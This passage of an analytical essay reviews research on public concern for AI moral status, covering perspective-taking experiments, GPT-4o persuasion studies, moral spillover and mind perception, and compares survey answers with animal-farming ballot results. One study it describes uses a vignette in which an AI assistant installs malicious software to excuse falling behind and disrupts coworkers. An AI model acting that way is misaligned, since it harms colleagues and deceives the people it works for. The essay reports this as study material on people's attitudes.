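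The negative remainder may instead be a statistical artifact. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but they couldn't randomly assign empathy. Soft-hearted people probably feel more for any character in a story and also care more about AI to begin with, so the calculation would overestimate the effect of empathy. Since the parts have to add up to a total near zero, that overestimate would push the remainder below zero even if objectivity had no benefit. The researchers checked several possible confounding traits and advise caution about this part of the model.

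Telling people to imagine the emulation's feelings did not raise their concern for it, or even their empathy, more than giving them no instructions. This fits a meta-analysis by McAuliffe and others, which Ladak and colleagues cite. It found that, in studies about humans, people told to imagine someone's feelings felt more empathy than people told to stay objective, mostly because the instruction to stay objective reduced empathy.

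With about 90 people in each group, the studies could easily have missed a small effect. Compared with no instruction, perspective taking could plausibly have changed concern for emulations by anywhere from −0.6 to +0.4 points on the seven-point scale. For pigs the range is roughly −0.05 to +0.85, so perspective taking may well raise concern for them. Because everyone read a story, neither study shows whether the story itself raised concern. The emulation study partly repeated the pig study with a new subject, but the same team ran both, and no independent replication appears to exist.

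### When a chatbot makes the case

In a more recent experiment, 400 US adults recruited through Prolific each had a short conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. With half of them, the model argued that harming a digital human, meaning an exact simulation of a person's body and brain, would be as wrong as harming a biological one. With the others, it argued the same about chimpanzees.

Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how bad it would be to harm a digital human and a chimpanzee, on a scale where 100 means as bad as harming a typical human. Among people who discussed digital humans, the average rating for harming one rose from 44 to 57. The reported effect size of 0.59 seems to compare this rise with the standard deviation of people's changes, because the 12.5-point rise is only about a third of the standard deviation of the original ratings. Among people who discussed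 chimpanzees, the average rating for harming one rose less, from 84 to 88, but it had less room to rise.

The survey stated that digital humans would have exactly the same capacity to suffer as biological humans, but people rated that capacity at an average of 54 out of 100 before the conversation and 64 after it. Like the AIMS respondent who wrote that AI tools can't experience feelings, many people evidently didn't accept the premise, so their low concern may partly reflect doubt that digital humans could suffer.

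The chimpanzee group serves as the control that Lima and colleagues' study lacked. If ratings of digital humans change just because people give them twice, they should change in both groups. But the control doesn't remove demand effects, because each group could tell which of its ratings the model was trying to raise. After the conversation, the survey also showed people their original answers and asked them to change any that no longer fitted their views. The researchers say demand effects probably explain some or much of the result, and they planned to question the same people again about a month later. No independent replication appears to have been published.

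A smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), did follow people up, but it covered moral judgements in general, not AI's moral status. A chatbot tried to persuade 53 people to make stricter or more lenient judgements, and 47 of them provided follow-up data. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Extreme answers tend to move back towards the middle anyway, so the fair test is to compare these changes with those after conversations with a second chatbot that discussed neutral subjects. The study makes it more plausible that conversations can have lasting effects, but its sample is small.

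### One AI's misconduct

Moral spillover is the transfer of a moral attitude from one being to others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested whether an AI that behaves badly lowers people's concern for other AIs. Participants read about a human or AI assistant who downloaded software at work. In one version, the download was routine. In the other, the assistant installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupted everyone else's work.

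Participants then rated the assistant and others of its kind. The researchers measured concern with adapted versions of the six AIMS Treatment items, including the one on respect. The table shows each group's average concern on a scale from 1 to 7. The first experiment had 720 participants and the second had 684.

| Experiment | Group rated | After routine conduct | After misconduct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
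| First | Chatbot assistants | 3.82 | 3.45 | −0.37 |
| First | Human assistants | 5.89 | 5.53 | −0.36 |
| Second | AIs in general | 4.28 | 3.65 | −0.63 |
| Second | Humans in general | 6.59 | 6.34 | −0.25 |

In the first experiment, one chatbot's misconduct lowered concern for chatbots by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the second, one AI's misconduct lowered concern for all AIs by a little under half a standard deviation. The same team ran both experiments, but the second gave the assistant a name and asked about a much broader group, so it is a conceptual replication.

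The evidence for the "double standard" in the paper's title is weaker for concern. Manoli and colleagues report that one human's misconduct had no significant effect on concern for humans in general (*p* = 0.47). But the published averages and standard errors imply that concern fell by 0.25 points, with a standard error of about 0.07, which would be clearly significant in an ordinary two-group test. The results probably differ because the paper's test combines the variation in all four groups, and answers about AIs varied far more than answers about humans. Concern still fell further for AIs than for humans. The double standard is clearer in people's ratings of how likely the group was to act immorally, which rose by 1.1 points for AIs and hardly at all for humans.

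Both experiments also lost many participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks. The losses were uneven across groups. In the second experiment, 183 people remained in the group that read about a well-behaved AI, but only 149 in the group that read about a well-behaved human. Dropping people after random assignment can make groups less comparable.

No outside group appears to have replicated the moral spillover result. The closest independent evidence is about competence. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments on government welfare programmes in which Longoni and others found that one algorithm's mistake damaged people's opinion of other algorithms more than one person's mistake damaged their opinion of other people.

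If spillover works the same way outside experiments, news about a few badly behaved systems could have contributed to the fall in sympathy that AIMS recorded after 2023. The experiments compared misconduct only with routine work, so it is less clear that good conduct would raise sympathy.

### Does using chatbots change concern for them?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to use or avoid a chatbot and then measured their moral concern for AI. In the AIMS survey, people who see and read more about AI tend to express more concern for it, but people who are already sympathetic may seek it out more.

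Research on robots offers some hints. *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) reviews studies in which friendly contact with one robot improved attitudes to robots in general. In another study, contact made attitudes worse among people who already disliked robots. Most of this research measures attitudes or intentions, and people can like robots without thinking it matters how robots are treated.

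The evidence on how descriptions of AI affect mind perception is better. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or a five-minute video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.76 among people who saw the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. For emotional capacities, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62.

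Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants, who rated ten of the original capacities, and found the effect again. Few findings in this area have been repeated so closely, even by the original team. But the experiments measured mind perception, not moral concern, and most people rated the models low on emotion even after watching the companion video.

### Small samples and many outcomes

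Brandt, in *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, showed US students scenes from the television series *Black Mirror* in which a digital copy of a woman's mind becomes her household assistant. One group saw only the copy learning what it was. A second group also saw it being trained on its owner's behalf through sensory deprivation, and a third saw all of this and its life of service. Students who saw everything felt more concern for the character than those who saw only the start (*p* = 0.02). The groups' general views about how people should treat sentient AI did not differ significantly.

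It would be tempting to conclude that sympathy for one AI doesn't spread to others. But only 102 of the original 169 students gave complete answers, or about 34 per group. With groups that small, a difference has to reach roughly half a standard deviation to be significant:

**smallest significant effect ≈ 1.96 × √(2 ÷ people per group) = 1.96 × √(2 ÷ 34) ≈ 0.48**

The study would usually miss a real effect of 0.2. If the effect did pass the significance threshold by luck, the study would report it as more than twice its true size. This is one reason surprising results from small studies often shrink when someone repeats them.

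Testing many outcomes can also produce false positives, as can comparing dozens of items between AIMS waves. If a study tests eleven unrelated outcomes at the 5% significance level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. The chance would be lower in a study like Lima and colleagues', because answers about different rights tend to be correlated. Their overall result also doesn't depend on a single outcome, since support rose for ten rights. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove a demand effect, which can shift every answer at once.

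Most of these experiments also measured opinions within minutes of the intervention. People who have just read about a suffering emulation have it fresh in their minds, so their answers may be a poor guide to what they will think next month.

### Older experiments on the moral circle

Researchers were trying to widen the moral circle before they asked about AI. *Expanding the moral circle* (Laham, 2009) found in three studies that people drew larger circles when they decided which beings to exclude than when they decided which to include. The AIMS statement is about whether sentient AI deserves to be "included", so a version about leaving AI out might show more support for including it. No direct replication of Laham's result appears to have been published.

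*When closing the human-animal divide expands moral concern* (Bastian et al., 2012) found across three studies that comparing animals to humans increased moral concern, but comparing humans to animals did not. *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults* (Zhou, Bowie and colleagues, 2024) later tested a related idea and found that describing animals as having human-like mental states did not make people less willing to liken other humans to animals. This result limits how far the original finding extends but does not contradict it, because the later paper measured dehumanization of people rather than concern for animals.

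The clearest successful replication concerns how the moral circle narrows. In another 2012 paper, Bastian and others had 66 students rate the minds of two animals, one that would become meat and one that would go on grazing. The students attributed less mind to the animal that would become meat, with an effect size of 0.40. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) registered their plan with peer reviewers before collecting data, then repeated the test with 959 American meat-eaters and found an effect of 0.30. The result supports the idea that people see less mind in beings they have a reason to use, but nobody appears to have run the equivalent test with an AI.

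## Do the answers predict how people vote and behave?

No electorate appears to have voted on rights for a sentient AI, so the best check on these surveys is how people vote on animal issues. Since 2022, Switzerland and four American cities and counties have voted on measures against slaughterhouses or factory farms. Support ranged from 15% to 62%, but some of the measures had little in common with the bans in the AFT survey.

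### Five votes on animal farming

In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported banning new slaughterhouses within the city limits. Almost exactly the same share of AFT respondents with an opinion supported banning slaughterhouses altogether, probably by coincidence. According to Rethink Priorities, the group behind the Sioux Falls measure didn't want a slaughterhouse nearby but said it supported slaughterhouses elsewhere. A resident who ate meat could therefore vote yes just to avoid the smell.

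The Swiss vote in September 2022 was closer to AFT's statement on factory farming. It was nationwide, and the measure's supporters were concerned about animals. The measure would have phased out factory farming within 25 years and applied similar standards to imports, and 37% of voters supported it.

Denver voted in November 2024 on the measure whose wording was closest to "I support a ban on slaughterhouses". The proposed ballot title asked voters to prohibit slaughterhouses in the city from January 2026 and to give affected workers priority for job training (Colorado Veterinary Medical Association, *Denver Initiative 309*, 2024). But the city had only one slaughterhouse, which processed lambs, and shops could have kept selling meat from elsewhere. The measure received 120,342 yes votes, or 36%, according to *Lessons from a New Wave of Pro-Animal Ballot Initiatives* (2025), a guest post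 for Animal Charity Evaluators by the campaign leader Aidan Kankyoku.

On the same day, voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on "Concentrated Animal Feeding Operations", a federal term for large animal farms. Ballotpedia's *Sonoma County, California, Measure J, Concentrated Animal Feeding Operations Initiative (November 2024)* (2024) records 36,268 votes in favour and 205,985 against. Nearby Berkeley passed a similar ban with 62% of the vote, but the only business there that met the definition, a racecourse's stables, had already closed.

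| Vote | Effect of a yes vote | Earlier polls or forecasts | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2022 | Phase out factory farming nationwide | About 60% before the campaign, by one recollection | 37% |
| Sioux Falls, 2022 | Prevent new slaughterhouses in the city | Metaculus forecasters expected less support than it got | 48% |
| Denver, 2024 | Close the city's one slaughterhouse | 36% for, 49% against, 15% undecided | 36% |
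| Sonoma County, 2024 | Phase out about 21 large farms in three years | 56% for in July 2023, 42% for in March 2024 | 15% |
| Berkeley, 2024 | Prevent large animal farms from opening | Campaigners expected to win | 62% |

### How well did the polls do?

The poll figures for Denver and Sonoma come from *Almira Tanner & Aidan Kankyoku on their grassroots ballot initiatives*, a How I Learned to Love Shrimp interview with the campaign leaders. The Denver poll looks accurate, since 36% supported the ban more than a year before the election and 36% voted for it. Kankyoku concluded that campaigns should count undecided voters as noes, as an experienced campaigner had recommended.

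One success is weak support for that rule. The Denver campaign had commissioned several polls, but the results were so mixed that it disregarded them all, and Kankyoku picked out the accurate one after the election. The rule would have failed in Sonoma, where counting the undecided as opponents in the March 2024 poll still leaves 42% in favour, nearly three times the actual result.

The first Sonoma poll was done before the ballot text existed, so the pollsters simply asked, as AFT did, whether people would support banning large animal farms or factory farms. By November 2024, voters had read about fines and a three-year deadline, and the measure's opponents had spent over $2 million, about eight times as much as its supporters. The local Democratic Party and every city in the county had come out against it. Tanner, who led the campaign, thinks that money, endorsements and the measure's confusing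 wording all contributed to the defeat, but nobody can say how much each mattered.

The 85% of Sonoma's voters who voted against the measure did not necessarily approve of factory farming. One opponent told KQED that the measure had "nothing to do with animal welfare" and that local farmers took great care of their animals. The campaign ran a poll after the election. According to Tanner, respondents reported voting in the same proportions as the county, yet more than half agreed that society should move away from factory farming.

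At least 50% of those respondents agreed with the statement. If 15% had voted yes, then at least 35% had voted no and still agreed, which is about two in five of the no voters (35 ÷ 85). The statement came at the end of a long set of questions about the subject, which may have encouraged agreement. Even so, many people endorsed a general aim but had rejected a law that would have advanced it. AFT respondents seem to have done much the same when they supported closing slaughterhouses but also called diet a personal choice.

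### Does Denver support the high figure or the low one?

Among people who took a side, 47% supported a slaughterhouse ban in the first AFT survey and 19% did in Rethink Priorities' larger survey. Denver's 36% vote for a ban falls between the two, so defenders of either survey can cite it as support.

Denver's voters are much more liberal than the country as a whole, and in AFT, liberals are more opposed to animal farming. Closing one lamb plant would also have had little effect on voters' food prices. Some voters may have wanted the plant gone for reasons unrelated to lambs, as in Sioux Falls. The only precinct that voted for the ban was in Globeville, the slaughterhouse's own neighbourhood. This all suggests that a national ban would have got less than 36% of the vote.

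However, the campaign against the ban was unusually strong. Opponents spent over $2 million, while the supporters' budget was about $300,000. A lobbyist told Kankyoku that the Democratic Party's position alone could move the result by at least 20 points in either direction. If that is right, the same voters might have passed the ban with the party's backing. But Kankyoku doubts that the endorsement mattered that much, and Berkeley passed its ban even though the local party opposed it. Denver's voters were also not rejecting every measure, since 64% backed collective bargaining for city employees in the early count reported by Axios' *Live election results* (2024).

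A ballot records what people decide after a particular campaign, and a different campaign could have produced a different result, so the Denver vote doesn't reveal a true level of support that the surveys missed. But voters do hear arguments about costs before they decide, as Rethink Priorities' respondents did and AFT's did not. It would be unwise to plan a national ban on the assumption that support would be near 47%, and Denver's 36% is better read as what such a proposal can get in a favourable area.

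The result also shows that many people will vote against an industry they buy from. Kankyoku estimates that at most 10% of the city is vegetarian or vegan. Even if they made up 10% of voters and all voted yes, the other 26 points of the yes vote would have come from people who eat meat.

### Voting to ban what you buy

Economists call the difference between how people vote and what they buy the vote-buy gap. In the best-known case, 63% of California voters supported a ban on small cages for laying hens in 2008. The agricultural economist Lusk pointed out in *Why don't people vote like they shop* that 90% to 95% of the eggs Californians bought at the time came from hens in such cages.

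That comparison has a weakness, because voters and shoppers aren't the same people. Those who voted for the ban might have bought few eggs, and those who bought the most might have stayed at home. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, dealt with this by having the same people shop and vote, with real food and real money. Their team included Bailey Norwood, who had repeated the AFT questions the year before. Lusk, in *Why don't we vote like we shop*, describes the procedure:

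1. Each participant chose between a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with conventional eggs, a snack without animal products, and buying nothing.
2. The researchers put participants into small or large groups.
3. Each group voted on whether to ban the conventional cookie for its members.

*Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports that about 80% of those in the control group who chose snacks with eggs from caged hens then voted to ban them. This suggests that people's purchases don't reveal everything about their preferences. The researchers also ran other versions of the experiment to test possible explanations.

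The combination can be perfectly rational. A shopper who pays more for cage-free eggs helps only the hens that lay those eggs, while a ban helps every hen it covers:

**buy cage-free eggs if: value of helping one hen × hens that lay for you > extra cost to you**

**vote for the ban if: value of helping one hen × hens the ban covers > extra cost to you**

Suppose cage-free eggs would cost Ruth, the imaginary respondent from earlier, an extra $30 a year. Two hens lay all the eggs she eats, and she would pay $1 to improve the life of each. Buying cage-free eggs is worth $2 to her but costs $30, so she buys the cheaper ones. A ban on cages would cost her the same $30 but help a million hens. She would have reason to vote for it even if she valued helping each hen at a hundredth of a cent, since helping all of them would be worth $100 to her.

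Moschini (2025) applies this distinction between private purchases and public benefits to a later California egg ban, using real voting and egg-purchase data, and finds that the size of the gap depends on egg prices. A less flattering explanation is that because a single vote almost never decides an election, people can vote for a ban to express disapproval with little chance of changing the result. Some of them might be dismayed if the ban passed.

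Shopping habits alone can't refute a stated policy preference, so the fact that nearly all Americans eat meat doesn't prove AFT's slaughterhouse figure wrong.

But the egg results don't show that the survey figure for a slaughterhouse ban predicts votes. Groups that banned the conventional cookie could still have another kind, and Californians could still buy eggs. A national ban on slaughterhouses would take away most meat, not just make it more expensive or more humane. People who will pay a little more for a reform they support may still refuse to give up the product.

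### What could test the answers about AI?

State laws are a partial test. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property or marrying. These measures are consistent with surveys in which only about a third of Americans support legal rights for a sentient AI.

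But the laws are weak evidence that the surveys are right, because legislators passed them without a public vote. The Idaho and Utah laws also list AI alongside animals and parts of the natural world, so their sponsors may have been thinking mainly of campaigns to give legal rights to rivers and lakes. Neither law cites public opinion as a reason, so they don't show that polls influenced anyone.

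A law against AI personhood is also consistent with the more sympathetic answers in AIMS. Someone could support both Utah's law and welfare standards for sentient AI, just as animal cruelty laws protect dogs without treating them as persons. The most popular AIMS proposal, a global ban on developing sentience in AI, is even harder to compare with legislation because no single state or country can pass one.

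Evidence about individual behaviour is just as thin. In a study by Spence and others, 167 students watched a video in which a human or a robot asked them to sign a petition for robot rights. Overall, 46% said they would, and the response was about the same whether the human or the robot asked. Signing a petition is closer to political action than agreeing with a survey statement, but these students only said what they would do, and signing takes a few seconds.

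It would also help to know how much the subject matters to people compared with other issues. AIMS asks whether people agree that AI welfare is one of the world's most important social issues, but they could say the same of any number of issues, so their answers don't produce a ranking. Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, so an issue counts only if people think of it unprompted.

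In the Denver and Sonoma animal campaigns, organisers found that people's main concern about factory farming was the animals. But voters also had to consider jobs and the price of eggs, and Kankyoku concluded that they weren't used to treating animals as a political issue. AI welfare is far less familiar, so concern for it may influence people even less when something else is at stake.

The contrast between Berkeley and Sonoma suggests that answers about AI might change if protecting or banning it threatened something people had. Berkeley's ban threatened no existing business, while Sonoma's threatened about 21 farms and got a quarter as much support. The two places also differ in their politics and their attachment to farming, so the threat to farms can't explain the whole gap. Questions about sentient AI currently resemble Berkeley's ballot because most respondents don't believe they own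 or use sentient AI, so protecting or banning it seems to take nothing away from them.

### Do attitudes matter apart from behaviour?

In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), the AIMS researchers Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues give two main reasons for their view that attitudes "deserve study in their own right, not just as proxies for behavior".

Attitudes have effects of their own, because people discuss their views and published polls can influence how others vote. Anthis and colleagues also treat sentience as a label that people place on certain beings, which gives those beings a social status. On that view, public opinion about AI partly determines how society treats it, whether or not any machine can feel.

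The other reason is that people often want their attitudes to count for more than their habits. Anthis and colleagues mention people who vote to make recycling compulsory but didn't recycle when it was optional, and dieters who pay a coach to keep them on a plan. Similarly, many people worry about online privacy but do little to protect it. The usual response is to look for protections that don't depend on their daily choices, and few would conclude that these people don't really want privacy.

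The objection is that respondents can give an opinion about a hypothetical being without giving anything up. The dieter knows what it is like to go without cake, and the voter knows what sorting rubbish involves. Both hold their attitudes despite some experience of what acting on them requires. Most AIMS respondents have had no such experience, so they may have no settled attitude for their behaviour to fall short of.

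The objection holds for policy questions but is much weaker elsewhere. A finding that people are uneasy about cruelty to machines is informative even if they never act on their unease, because it can shape how they talk about AI and what they teach their children. But a finding that people support legal rights or a ban is a claim about what they would accept from a government, including the policy's drawbacks.

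This matters more because people act on polls. Sonoma's campaigners went ahead partly because 56% of respondents in their first poll supported a ban, although a former strategist for the Humane Society of the United States has said they would never launch a measure that started below 60%. Anthis and colleagues use the AIMS results to advise policymakers to put safety first. People who use a survey to make decisions like these will rely on it as a prediction, even if the researchers intended it to measure something else.
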